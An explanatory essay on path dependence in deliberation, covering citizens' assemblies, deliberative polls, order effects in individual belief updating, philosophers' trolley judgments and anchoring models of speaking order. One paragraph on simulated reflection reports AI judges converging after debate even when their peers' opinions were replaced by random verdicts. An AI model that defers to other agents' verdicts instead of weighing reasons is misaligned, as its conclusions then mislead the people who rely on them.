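# Path dependence and order effects in extended human deliberation

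## Deliberation, its endpoint, and what path dependence means

Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons and information and use them to reconsider their views. Parliaments and trial juries deliberate, and since the 1970s public authorities and universities have also organized deliberation among ordinary citizens. They do this in what political scientists call mini-publics, which are groups, usually chosen by lot, that meet to learn about a public question and discuss it. Each group finishes with a questionnaire or a vote on recommendations, and the view or decision it settles on is its endpoint. A deliberation is path-dependent if the same people, with the same starting views and the same reasons available, could have reached a different endpoint had the discussion taken a different course.

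In 2018, health authorities in the Forest of Dean, a rural district of England, asked a group of residents to compare possible sites for a hospital and choose one. The case comes from Česnulaitytė's chapter *Models of representative deliberative processes* in the OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020), which draws on 289 exercises of this kind. Because the residents deliberated only once, we cannot tell whether they would have picked the same site if they had heard the same witnesses in the reverse order or had a different facilitator (the person who leads the discussion and keeps it fair).

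The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the changes of opinion in its events as the conclusions the public would reach if people had the chance to become better informed and more engaged. If running the same event in a different order would have changed opinions differently, the event shows only one of several conclusions an informed public might reach, and whoever set the schedule determined which one.

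### How a mini-public runs

Mini-publics come in a dozen or so formats, of which three matter most here.

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab counts more than 150 of them in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. Each begins as an ordinary opinion poll, in which interviewers question a random sample about an issue. They then invite the members of the sample to spend a weekend deliberating on the issue. Those who accept receive briefing materials that lay out the competing arguments. The organizers assign them at random to small groups with trained moderators, and each group prepares questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Group discussions alternate with panel sessions. At the end, everyone answers the original questionnaire again in private, and the poll's result is the difference between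 the two sets of answers. Nobody asks the participants to agree, and the organizers discourage shows of hands during the weekend.

A citizens' assembly lasts longer and ends in joint recommendations. The first one met in British Columbia in 2004 to consider a new voting system for the province. Members start with a learning phase, in which they hear and question experts, interest groups and people affected by the issue. They can commonly ask for more witnesses if they feel something is missing. Then they take submissions from the wider public, discuss the options in facilitated groups and draft recommendations. Finally they vote, most often by simple majority, and those on the losing side often get a minority report. The Irish assembly of 2016 to 2018 went through five issues in this way, from abortion to climate change, with the same hundred or so members.

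The citizens' jury goes through the same phases in less time. Ned Crosby designed it in the United States in 1971 for 12 to 24 people, who would meet for several consecutive days, hear witnesses and answer a set question. Česnulaitytė reports a higher average number of participants because she groups these juries with Canadian and Australian panels, which usually have 36 to 45 members and spread their meetings over weeks.

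| | Deliberative poll | Citizens' assembly | Citizens' jury or panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of participants | 226 | 90 | 34 |
| Average days of meetings | 1.6 | 18.8 | 4.1 |
| First to last meeting | consecutive days | 47 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Endpoint | private answers, before and after | detailed joint recommendations, usually by vote | joint recommendations |

These averages all come from Česnulaitytė and cover only events that a public authority commissioned. They therefore exclude most deliberative polls, which academics ran as experiments, and include only six assemblies.

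The form of the endpoint affects how easy path dependence is to notice. In a poll, a small effect from the running order moves the average only slightly. In an assembly of 90 that splits 46 to 44, the same small effect reverses the recommendation if it leads two members of the majority to switch sides. A public vote also shows members where everyone else stands, which a sealed questionnaire does not. A longer process could weaken or strengthen path dependence, because more days give an early impression more time to fade but also give the organizers more choices about the order of sessions. The OECD recommends at least four full days in person for any process meant to yield informed recommendations, well over twice the length of the average deliberative poll in its data.

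These boundaries do not always hold in practice, because a private questionnaire can become a decision if someone has promised to follow the result. In 2017 the South Korean government convened 471 citizens for three days, in what it called a deliberative poll, to decide whether work on two nuclear reactors should resume. They recommended resuming it, and the government did.

### What deliberation is supposed to approach

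Political scientists who study deliberative polls have a name for the target. A person's full-consideration attitude is the one he or she would hold with unlimited information and unlimited reflection. They put attitudes to a policy on a scale from 0 (entirely against) to 1 (entirely for), write A for the present attitude and A* for the full-consideration one, and define the "appropriateness" of the present attitude as

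1 − |A − A*|.

Someone whose attitude is 0.3 today and would be 0.8 on full consideration scores 0.5, the difference between the two. The fully considered attitude, A*, is assumed to be the one that best fits the person's own values and interests. On this account, good deliberation moves people toward A*, while conformity or deference to confident speakers may well move them away from it.

Nobody has ever observed an A*, as people who use the concept acknowledge. They argue that they need it only as a touchstone, and that positing its existence is enough for that.

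I think it fair to call that posit stronger than it looks.

The symbol A* has no index for the order in which the person would encounter all that information, or for who would guide the reflection. Writing it as a single number assumes that the result would be the same whatever the order and whoever the guide. That may be true, since someone with unlimited time could go back over everything. No finite deliberation can prove it, but comparing several can show whether order and guidance matter less as people deliberate longer.

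### The endpoint as a function

The influences are easier to keep apart in symbols. Let Y be the endpoint of a deliberation, and write

Y = f(V, R, s, m, T, u).

V stands for the participants' starting views, R for the reasons and information available to them, s for the order in which they meet that material, m for the facilitator, and T for the length of the deliberation. u covers chance factors that no organizer sets, such as who happens to speak first or who slept badly. Path dependence means that Y varies while V and R stay fixed. Four different findings can look like path dependence, and each needs its own test.

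**Order effects.** An order effect is a difference in Y that comes from s alone. To show one, the organizer has to assign the order at random, because two towns that happened to use different timetables will also differ in many other ways. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment that did this in a deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002. The 133 participants discussed the future of the local airport and whether towns should share the property-tax revenue from new business development. Eight small groups, chosen at random, discussed the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing in the afternoon, while the other eight did the reverse. On Sunday everyone discussed both issues. Participants gave their views by telephone beforehand, then again after the first session and at the end.

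The results show how easily one can mistake the effect of having discussed a subject for an order effect. One index, running from −1 to 1, measured preference for voluntary or state-encouraged revenue sharing over purely local control. By the second questionnaire, the revenue-first groups had moved .313 toward sharing and the airport-first groups −.012. (One sentence of the manuscript swaps the labels; the summary in *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, from J-PAL, a research center for randomized trials, has them right.) Half the participants had just spent a session on the subject and the other half had not, so R differed, and the gap of .325 is not an order effect. Over the rest of the weekend, the airport-first groups moved .318 and the revenue-first groups a further .090. The total shifts were therefore about .31 and .40, and only the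 remaining gap of roughly .10 could be an order effect.

It may well be chance. People in a group influence one another, so it is safer to count groups than individuals, and there were eight groups on each side. If the shifts of single groups have a standard deviation d, the difference between two averages of eight has a standard error of d × √(1/8 + 1/8), or d/2. An order effect would then have to be about as large as d to reach the usual threshold of two standard errors. Farrar and colleagues give further reasons for caution about the last stage: discussing one issue may prepare people better for the other than the reverse, the joint session on Sunday may alter the effect of the earlier sequence, and people may keep thinking about the morning's discussion during the afternoon. Their design varied the order of issues, so it can't show whether the order of arguments within one issue matters.

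**Starting composition.** Two groups may reach different conclusions because they had different members. Lindell (2023), in *Internal dynamics at work*, reports that opinions moved in an anti-immigrant direction in a Finnish deliberation on immigration, and that the small number of immigrants in the discussion groups was one important factor. When starting composition (V) differs, the endpoints could differ even if the sequence and the facilitator had no influence. Opposite verdicts from juries in neighboring towns are therefore weak evidence of path dependence until someone has compared what their members thought on the first morning.

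Randomly assigning people to groups makes the mix in each group vary by chance, so researchers can test how that mix affects changes in members' views. When participants choose their own groups, friends and allies sit together, and researchers cannot separate the effect of the company from the reasons for choosing it. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, developed a statistical method for measuring persuasion within small groups and applied it to a large randomized experiment. Deliberative polls routinely assign people at random, which is why much of the evidence on group composition comes from them, including the finding from 21 polls that groups on average moved slightly toward the middle.

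**Random variation between runs.** Even with V, R, s, m and T fixed, Y may differ from run to run because of u. The direct test would be to rerun the same group from the same starting point, but this is nearly impossible with people because they remember the first run. Researchers have come close with online teams. The data in *My Team Will Go On* (2020) come from 669 team chats in which the same people worked together several times under fresh pseudonyms, mostly without knowing that they had met before. The earlier experiments that produced the data also openly reunited some teams to study path dependence. The researchers measured viability (roughly, whether a team can go on working together), not opinions. Opinions would be harder to study this way, because people would remember the earlier arguments even if they didn't recognize who had made them.

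The usual substitute is to run many groups from one population on the same timetable and look at the spread of their endpoints. That spread reflects both chance events during deliberation and differences in who is in each group. Some of it is also inconsistency, because people who answer the same questionnaire twice with no discussion in between will change some of their answers. A comparison group that does not deliberate shows how much of the spread comes from this inconsistency.

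Only some random variation is path dependence. If people tick boxes a little carelessly, the errors mostly cancel and have nothing to do with the course of the discussion. But suppose that ten groups hear the case for a policy first and ten hear the case against first. Under each order, five groups finish with 20 percent support and five with 80, depending on which side the first confident speaker took. Both orders average 50 percent, so the experiment shows no order effect, even though every group's endpoint depended on its first few minutes. A null result on order therefore doesn't rule out path dependence, and researchers have to look at the spread of results as well as the averages.

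**New reasons.** When people change their minds because they learned something relevant, deliberation is working as intended. Lindell finds broad agreement among theorists that a desirable change of opinion should at least reflect sound information and a capacity to use it, freedom from group pressure, or ethical gains such as understanding of others. In her view, change alone is not evidence of quality, and a participant who understands the issue better may keep the same opinion. If two groups differ because one missed a reason, the gap should close once that group hears it, as most of it did in New Haven.

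Assemblies make this harder to apply because members can ask for more witnesses. A group whose early discussion happens to turn to costs may bring in an economist, while a group that starts with fairness may bring in a different witness. By the end the two groups hold different reasons, so R is partly a product of the path, and each group can defend its conclusion by pointing to what it heard. Whether the resulting difference counts as legitimate depends on whether R is defined as what the group heard or as everything it could have heard. The second definition suits the question about path dependence better, since under the first an organizer could make any outcome legitimate by controlling the witness list.

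### Why simulated reflection raises the same question

Idealized reflection is a hypothetical process in which people think under improved conditions, and the result is treated as what they really value. Some proposals would have a computer simulate it. A simulator, meaning the person or system that sets up and runs such a process, must supply V and R and also set the order in which the simulated people meet the reasons, the guidance they receive, and how long they deliberate. Unless f is flat in s, m and T, whoever fixes these settings is choosing among endpoints, perhaps without noticing. Unlike the organizers of an assembly, a simulator can reset the participants and run them again. But agreement among simulated participants would be poor evidence that reasons had brought them together. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), AI judges who ruled on whether candidate answers were correct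 largely converged after one round of debate. The experimenters then replaced the other judges' opinions with verdicts drawn at random, 82 percent of them "correct", each with an empty template for a justification. The random verdicts reproduced most of the convergence.

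## How the order of arguments changes one person's conclusion

The simplest order effect occurs when one person, thinking alone, reaches a different conclusion because the same arguments came in a different order. The benchmark is a Bayesian reasoner, who revises beliefs by the rules of probability and reaches the same conclusion whatever the order.

### The Bayesian benchmark

Suppose a town councillor thinks a new bus line is as likely to pay for itself as not, so her odds are 1 to 1. She reads a passenger survey whose result is three times as likely if the line will pay as if it won't, and she multiplies her odds by three. She then reads a cost report whose result is twice as likely if the line won't pay, so she halves her odds to 3 to 2, or 60 percent. If she reads the cost report first, her odds go to 1 to 2 and then to 3 to 2. If the two documents overlap, she has to discount the second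 for what she already learned from the first. The order still makes no difference, because the total adjustment depends only on how probable the two findings together are if the line will pay and if it won't.

Philosophers call this procedure conditioning. It assumes that she becomes certain of the evidence, here the contents of the two documents. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey pointed out that much ordinary learning is different. Someone hears an actor's voice and is pretty sure that it is John Gielgud's and not Laurence Olivier's, but could not say what it was about the sound that settled it. Jeffrey's rule covers such cases. If an experience moves the probability of E to q, the probability of any other claim A becomes

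P′(A) = q × P(A | E) + (1 − q) × P(A | not E).

Under this rule, order can matter. Suppose one snippet of speech leaves the listener 80 percent sure that the speaker is Gielgud, and another leaves her 30 percent sure. The rule sets the probability of E to q regardless of its previous value, so she ends up with the percentage from whichever snippet she hears last.

The order matters in this example because the example describes each experience by the probability it leaves the listener with, not by the strength of its evidence. A listener at 50 percent needs only moderate evidence to fall to 30, while a listener at 80 needs much stronger evidence to reach the same point. So "leaves her at 30 percent" stands for different evidence in the two orders. Starting from 50 percent, the first snatch would multiply her odds by 4 and the second by 3/7. If we treat those factors as the evidence, she ends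 at odds of 12 to 7, or 63 percent, in either order. Jeffrey's rule is therefore not irrational, but it suggests how a sensible person could go wrong. Many arguments, like the voice, leave a listener with an overall impression that she can't trace to any one sentence. If she takes the latest impression as her new view instead of combining it with the earlier ones, the last speaker determines her conclusion.

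Most people avoid this mistake when the evidence is simple. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, asked participants to guess which of two hidden states was the true one. They saw four signals one at a time, each correct 60 or 80 percent of the time depending on the version of the experiment, and stated their belief after each. In some sequences, three signals agreed and one, at varying positions, conflicted. With 80 percent signals, participants should end up 94 percent confident in the state that three signals favor, whatever the order. The conflicting signal's position made almost no difference to most participants. But for a quarter to a third of them, belief in the favored state was 25 to 57 percentage points lower when the conflicting signal came last, because they switched to the state that the evidence as a whole counted against. An average over all participants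 would show a moderate tilt toward the latest signal, which hardly any of them had.

Sarnoff also tested a consequence of Bayes' rule called prior sufficiency. A Bayesian's current belief sums up all the earlier evidence, so two people who are both 70 percent confident should respond identically to the next signal, however they reached that figure. Participants did not behave this way. Those whose beliefs were unaffected by the order of signals ended with more extreme beliefs when they had built up their starting belief signal by signal than when the experimenter gave them the same figure. The gap reached 15 points, about as much as one extra signal would add. This is path dependence within one person, without an order effect. If the same holds in an assembly, a member who reached a view over several sessions might respond differently to the next witness than one who got the same view from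 a summary.

### The belief-adjustment model

The best-known account of how people depart from the benchmark is the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. Its core is one equation:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × [s(xₖ) − R].

Sₖ is the strength of a person's belief after the kth piece of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. s(xₖ) is how strong that piece seems to the person, and R is the reference point against which the person judges it. When people simply sort evidence into for and against, R is 0 and s(xₖ) is positive or negative. The weight wₖ depends on the current belief, Sₖ₋₁. It is α × Sₖ₋₁ for unfavorable evidence and β × (1 − Sₖ₋₁) for favorable evidence, where α and β measure the person's sensitivity to each kind. The stronger the current belief, the more negative information lowers it and the less positive information raises it (Ibrahim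 and Shehata, 1993, *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*).

Suppose a person's belief starts at 0.5 and they meet two opposing arguments, each of strength 0.4, with α and β both equal to 1. The favorable argument moves the belief 40% of the way from its current value to 1, and the unfavorable one moves it 40% of the way from its current value to 0.

| | Start | After first argument | After second argument |
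|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable first | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.70 | 0.70 − 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.42 |
| Unfavorable first | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.58 |

The person ends up leaning against the proposal in one order and for it in the other. A Bayesian whose credence had risen from 0.5 to 0.7 would return to exactly 0.5 after hearing an equally strong argument against.

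If the favorable argument has strength f and the unfavorable one has strength u, the two orders lead to final beliefs that differ by f × u, whatever the starting belief. Strong arguments therefore produce large order effects, while two arguments of strength 0.1 produce a gap of only 0.01. When both arguments point the same way, order has no effect. Two favorable arguments of strengths a and b multiply the remaining distance to 1 by (1 − a) and (1 − b), and the product is the same in either order. If the two sides keep alternating with fresh arguments of strength 0.4, the gap grows toward 0.25, with belief settling near 0.375 when the opponents always speak last and near 0.625 when the supporters do.

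In the cases so far, the later item has counted for more, which psychologists call recency. The model predicts the opposite, primacy, in two situations. One is a short series of simple items that the person judges only at the end. The first item sets a starting point, and the person then makes a single adjustment for all the rest. If the items are complex, people tend to revise their view after each one instead, which favors recency. The other situation is a long series, in which people tire and become less sensitive to new evidence, so early items keep more of their influence. A day of opposing expert testimony should therefore favor whoever testifies last, but a very long process may not.

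The basic prediction has held up in experiments. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency when the evidence conflicted, and a stronger effect when the conflicting items differed more in value. Training participants in understanding the task did not remove it. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies the model to auditors, whose work involves weighing evidence in sequence. The psychology behind the equation is less certain. Hogarth and Einhorn describe people as starting from an anchor and adjusting away from it. But in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues ran four studies with 898 people and could not confirm that less time to adjust leaves estimates closer to the anchor.

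### When the early favorite wins

In the belief-adjustment model, an argument has a given strength, and order determines how much of that strength counts. Real arguments are more open to interpretation, and a listener who has begun to favor one side may rate the next argument as stronger if it supports that side. Psychologists call this predecisional distortion. The review *Predecisional Information Distortion and the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Early Preferences in Choice* describes how this distortion makes an early favorite more likely to be chosen. It can raise people's evaluation of the favorite, lower their evaluation of its rivals, or both.

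Russo, Carlson and Meloy (2006), in *Choosing an Inferior Alternative*, used this tendency to lead people to choose against their own preferences. Participants first chose between two restaurants, then adjusted a third until they found it as attractive as the one they had rejected. This produced a pair in which one restaurant was inferior by the participant's own judgment. Two weeks later, the same people compared that pair again under new names, one attribute at a time. According to Marginal Revolution's *Choosing an Inferior Alternative* (2007), the attribute that most favored the inferior restaurant came first, the second most favorable came last, and the least favorable ones came in the middle. With this order, 62 percent chose the inferior restaurant, compared with 41 percent for a control pair whose order was not designed to favor either restaurant.

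Some people chose the inferior restaurant even in the control pair, which would not have happened if their preferences had been firm and the method had measured them exactly. Two weeks and a fresh description were enough to change many choices without any manipulation, so the extra 21 points probably came from people whose initial preference was weak. The design also put favorable information at both ends, so recency may have contributed to the result. People may not be able to catch the error by introspection, because participants who chose the inferior restaurant were just as confident as those who chose the better one, and the amount of distortion people reported noticing was unrelated to the actual amount.

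In one of the experiments in *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences*, with 223 participants, people's final choices did not change significantly when they were no longer asked at every step which option was ahead. This suggests that the questions do not create the distortion. The effect also occurs when people evaluate only one option. *Information Distortion in the Evaluation of a Single Option* (Russo, Carlson and colleagues, 2006) reports three experiments in which people rated the attributes of a single option in line with their initial disposition toward it. Hearing arguments about one proposed law is closer to this situation than to a choice between two options.

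Distortion favors the first speaker, while belief adjustment usually favors the last. Which effect prevails seems to depend partly on how people process the first message. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied this with opposing political messages in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010). When people received both messages at once, the two neutralized each other. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the later one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who processed information deliberately had more stable opinions and gave more weight to the earlier message instead.

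### Moral dilemmas and professional philosophers

Moral principles should be firmer than opinions about restaurants or political slogans, at least among people whose job is to examine such principles. Cushman and Greene (2011) describe moral thinking as a tug-of-war between intuitions about particular cases and commitments to general principles, in which people move toward what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, where the two agree. Philosophers may have the same intuitions as everyone else but be better at telling which are sound.

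In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this on about 280 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy and on two comparison groups without one. Their best-known pair of cases comes from the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a man into its path. Many philosophers explain why pushing seems worse than switching by appealing to a traditional principle, the Doctrine of the Double Effect. It holds that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing someone as a foreseen side effect.

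People who saw Push first tended to condemn it and then condemn Switch to match, while those who saw Switch first tended to accept it but not Push. Order thus affected whether people saw a moral difference between the two cases, about as strongly in philosophers as in the other groups. The philosophers' views on the doctrine at the end of the questionnaire followed the same pattern. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports a larger shift when the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, pushed in the same direction as the first. Under one arrangement, 70 percent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28 percent under the other. Among respondents with a PhD and a specialization or competence in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 percent.

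In a larger follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether expertise reduces order effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch and one other case, either Push or Drop (where a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim). On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The average for Push changed less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second.

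| | Switch first | Push or Drop first |
|---|---|---|
| 2012: philosophers who rated the two cases the same | 54% | 73% |
| 2012: philosophers who endorsed the doctrine | 62% | 46% |
| 2015: all who rated Push and Switch the same | 24% | 45% |
| 2015: all who rated Drop and Switch the same | 46% | 70% |
| 2015: philosophers who endorsed the doctrine | 59% | 62% |
| 2015: others who endorsed the doctrine | 51% | 58% |

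Half the participants, chosen at random, were instructed to reflect before answering. They were asked to consider arguments for and against, and how they would respond to variants of the case or different descriptions of it, and they had to wait at least 15 seconds. Their median time on the first case was 98 seconds, against 49 for the others. Reflection changed their conclusions, since 39 percent rated the two cases the same, against 54 percent of those without the instructions. But it did not detectably reduce the difference between the two orders, and the study was large enough to have detected a modest reduction. The order effect was no smaller among philosophers who already knew the problem, who claimed expertise on it or who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. It was somewhat larger among specialists in ethics, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

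The effect on principles did not reappear in 2015, when philosophers endorsed the doctrine at nearly the same rate in both orders. The confidence interval rules out a difference as large as the 16 points found in 2012. But the 2015 questionnaire added a reflection condition, dropped the moral luck cases, and put questions about disasters between the dilemmas and the principles. Only 66 philosophers took a version close to the original, too few for a proper comparison.

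### Whether these are true order effects

This failed replication matters more than it may seem because the two studies have different results on the question about principles, which tests the effect of order alone. In a critique that Schwitzgebel (2015) describes and answers, the philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood distinguish the effect of order from the effect of new information. People who judge Switch second may simply have learned something relevant from Push, as with the half-finished weekend in New Haven. The question about principles avoids this problem because people answer it after seeing all the material.

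Schwitzgebel replies that a short questionnaire is unlikely to have taught professional philosophers anything that would justify a new view of two cases most of them already knew. This is persuasive for the 77 percent of philosophers in the second study who were familiar with both the trolley problem and the doctrine, but less so for the rest. Horne and Livengood also note that order is sometimes evidence, since a smile followed by a frown means something different from a frown followed by a smile, but the order of two hypothetical boxcar cases does not seem to be evidence of anything.

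Regina Rini, another critic, finds it odd that experts should show the effect at all. Peter Singer, for example, would not need to work out whether it is consistent to save a drowning child and ignore distant poverty, because he has defended an answer for more than forty years and would remember it. She infers that philosophers whose answers change with the order must be producing new ones, perhaps because they never settled on a view. This would do little harm if they don't base theories on those intuitions. The 2015 study asked about stability partly to meet this objection, but Rini doubts the answers because few professionals like to call their own opinions unstable. She would test philosophers who rely on a particular intuition in their work and regard it as reliable. Schwitzgebel guesses that the leading writers on trolley problems would pass such a test, and says that two studies from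 one team are hardly decisive. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, reports that later work has confirmed the findings.

In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) argues that an order effect doesn't by itself make intuitions unreliable, and that we should ask how many people would have judged differently in the other order. In an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man lies about a defect in order to sell his car. When the buyer was a stranger in the first version and a friend in the last, 88 percent of participants judged it worse to deceive the friend. In the reverse order, 66 percent did. Her method subtracts one figure from the other, so 22 percent of the judgments depended on order. By the same subtraction, 19 percent of the philosophers in 2012 would have judged differently whether Push and Switch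 are equivalent if they had seen the cases in the other order.

These figures are minimums, however, because if order moves some people in the opposite direction from the rest, the two groups partly cancel out in the subtraction. From the 2012 percentages alone, the share whose judgment depended on order could be between 19 and 73 percent. Even at the low figure, the chance of an order effect grows over a long argument, as Schwitzgebel points out, because a conclusion usually rests on several judgments. If each of five judgments had an independent 20 percent chance of depending on order, the chance that at least one did would be 67 percent.

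### From a minute's thought to weeks of it

These experiments are evidence against the claim that careful thinkers are immune to order effects, but they tested only brief reflection. Even participants told to reflect typically spent under two minutes on a case. One philosopher commenting on Schwitzgebel's reply observed that his colleagues almost never encounter several thought experiments in quick succession without a guiding question. Schwitzgebel agreed that the setting is artificial. He claims that people's opinions on such cases shift back and forth between occasions, not that a single questionnaire changes them permanently.

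If that is right, a person who returns to a question over several weeks, considering the arguments in a different order each time, has a fair chance of noticing the inconsistency. The danger is greater when the person commits to an early judgment before reconsidering it, for instance by building a principle on it. Knowing about order effects may not be enough to prevent them. A reader proposed warning philosophers about the effect and letting them revise their answers. Schwitzgebel, who had not run the experiment, thought this might well reduce the effect but could also increase it by strengthening their wish to be consistent.

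The trolley literature may itself be an example of prolonged reflection whose conclusions depended on its starting point. The philosopher Mike Otsuka raised this possibility in a 2008 article, which he quoted in response to Schwitzgebel. Many philosophers accept turning the trolley even when the side track loops back toward the five, so that only the one person's body stops it. Otsuka suggests they may do so because Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced the looping case alongside the original one, where turning seems acceptable. He gave undergraduates a case like Push and then a looping case of his own, and most of those who voted said that killing the one was wrong in both. They voted by a show of hands in a lecture, which is weak evidence, and Otsuka offered his explanation of the philosophers' views as a conjecture. In a preliminary look at published papers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no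 strong relationship between the order in which authors present the cases and the views they defend. That counts a little against the conjecture, though authors may not present the cases in the order in which they first met them as students.

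## How early speakers influence a group

Opinions in a group can change while members wait to speak, unlike the arguments a person considers one by one when thinking alone. The fourth member to speak has already listened to three others, and the view she states may have moved toward theirs. The first opinion stated can therefore influence all the rest, and this extra influence is called anchoring.

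### Three speakers

Suppose three committee members must decide what percentage of a grant to spend on a park. A wants 0, B wants 50 and C wants 100. They speak in turn, and each listener moves halfway from her current view to the one she has just heard.

| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| A announces 0 | 0 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| B announces 25 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 25 |
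| C announces 37.5 | 25 | 31.25 | 37.5 | 31.25 |

The average after one round is 31. C did not argue for 100 because she no longer believed in it by her turn. If the members speak in the opposite order, the same steps give an average of 69. The order of speaking moved the result by 38 points, even though each member had one turn and gave every speaker equal weight.

Further rounds can't undo the effect of speaking order. After the first round every view lies between 25 and 37.5, and someone who moves halfway toward a view inside that range stays inside it. In the opposite order the range is 62.5 to 75, which doesn't overlap with the first, so the two committees will never agree. If they keep the same speaking order, they drift slightly further apart, toward 29 and 71. Only something outside this process could bring them together, such as a new argument or a member returning to her original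 view.

### A model with reliable and unreliable members

In *Anchoring in Deliberations* (2018), the philosophers Hartmann and Rafiee Rad built a general model on this pattern. In the model, a group has to settle on a number, such as a probability or an amount of money. Members announce their current values one at a time, in a fixed order, and everyone else updates after each announcement.

When members regard one another as equally reliable, they move halfway toward each speaker's opinion, as in the committee. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad proved that such a group always converges on one value, and that each speaker's initial opinion counts twice as much toward that value as the next speaker's. With three members the weights are 4 to 2 to 1. In larger groups the first speaker's share is only slightly smaller and never falls below half, so in an assembly of 90 the first speaker would count for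 as much as the other 89 together. A real assembly should not be expected to behave this way, because the result depends on the assumption that people move halfway toward every speaker they hear.

The algebra in their proof also works if listeners move a fixed fraction of the way other than half. If they move a tenth of the way each time, each speaker counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before. In a group of twelve, the first speaker then has 14 percent of the total weight and the last has 4 percent, compared with about 8 percent each if all counted equally. Speaking first is less of an advantage when listeners are more stubborn, but it is still an advantage.

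Computer simulations modeled groups whose members differ in reliability (how good they are at finding the right value). Each member places herself and the current speaker in a low, medium or high reliability bracket, with some error in judging the speaker. She moves three-quarters of the way toward the view of someone one bracket above her and a quarter of the way toward that of someone one bracket below. She fully adopts the view of someone two brackets above her and ignores that of someone two brackets below. A member who defers to someone in a higher bracket also rates herself as more reliable afterward, which makes her harder for later speakers to shift.

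The simulations measured how often the final value was closest to a given member's initial opinion. A highly reliable member had much less influence when speaking in the middle or at the end than at the start. The first speaker had an advantage even when her reliability was 0.6 and everyone else's was 0.9. Finer brackets weakened this advantage when she was much less reliable than the others and strengthened it when she was much more reliable, but it persisted in every simulated case.

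### A model with rankings

Groups often have to rank options instead of estimating a number. In *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation* (2024), Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy simulated groups of 3 to 99 members who rank three options, with ties allowed. Each member starts with one of the 13 possible rankings, drawn at random. Members announce their rankings in the same order each round, for up to five rounds, and opinions usually settle after about three.

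After each announcement, a listener adopts the new ranking that makes this sum as small as possible:

w × d(announced, new)² + (1 − w) × d(current, new)².

Here d is the distance between two rankings, based roughly on how many pairs of options they order differently, and w is the speaker's weight, between 0 and 1. At w = 0 the listener ignores the speaker. At w = 0.5 she looks for a ranking midway between the two, so if she prefers a tram to a bus and the speaker prefers the bus, she may end up indifferent. Each speaker's weight is drawn at random and is the same for all listeners, so speaking first can be compared with being the most influential member. Finally, a majority vote on each pair of options produces the group's ranking. Rafiee Rad and colleagues then checked whose initial ranking it most resembled, counting ties.

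| Share of runs in which no one's initial ranking was closer to the group's | Groups of 3 | Groups of 26 or more |
|---|---|---|
| First speaker, without the highest weight | 54% | 35–37% |
| Member with the highest weight, not speaking first | 64% | about 8% |
| Everyone else | 25% | about 8% |

In a group of three, being the most influential member is a greater advantage than speaking first. In a group of seven, the most influential member's figure drops to 32 percent, well below the first speaker's, and in large groups her influence alone gives her no visible advantage.

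Part of that drop comes from how the model assigns weights. The highest of three random weights exceeds the second highest by 25 points on average, but with 99 weights the gap is only one point, so "the most influential member" is barely more influential than several others. But weight also had little effect when the researchers measured it as a continuous quantity, except for the first speaker. Speaking first didn't help a member with a weight of zero, but it helped a member with a weight near one enormously. When the first speaker also had the highest weight, groups of 23 or more always ended up with exactly her initial ranking.

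The advantage fades quickly down the speaking order. In groups of 51, the group's ranking was closer to a person's own by 22 percent of the maximum distance when that person spoke first instead of last. The gain was 10.5 percent for the second speaker, 5 for the third and 1.5 for the fourth, and position made no difference after that. Each gain is about half the previous one or less, much as in the model with numbers. By the fifth announcement, everyone has been pulled toward the same few opinions. The researchers doubt that reshuffling the order in every round would help much, because by the second round the new first speaker would already have moved toward the old one's opinion.

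The advantage of speaking first depends heavily on how much people defer to others. When Rafiee Rad and colleagues assumed that nobody gives a speaker more weight than they give themselves, the average advantage fell from 21.7 percent of the maximum distance to 4.7 percent, which was still five times the advantage of having the highest weight. The lower figure seems the better guide, since most people probably trust themselves at least as much as they trust the average stranger in a meeting.

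Anchoring also complicates a standard argument for deliberation. Majorities can contradict themselves by preferring a tram to a bus, a bus to a cycle path and a cycle path to a tram. Political theorists have hoped that discussion prevents such cycles by getting people to see the options along a common dimension. In this model, discussion does make the rankings fit together better, but most in the runs where the first speaker had the most influence. A group may therefore reach a coherent ranking because its members followed the first speaker, without coming to understand the issue in the same way.

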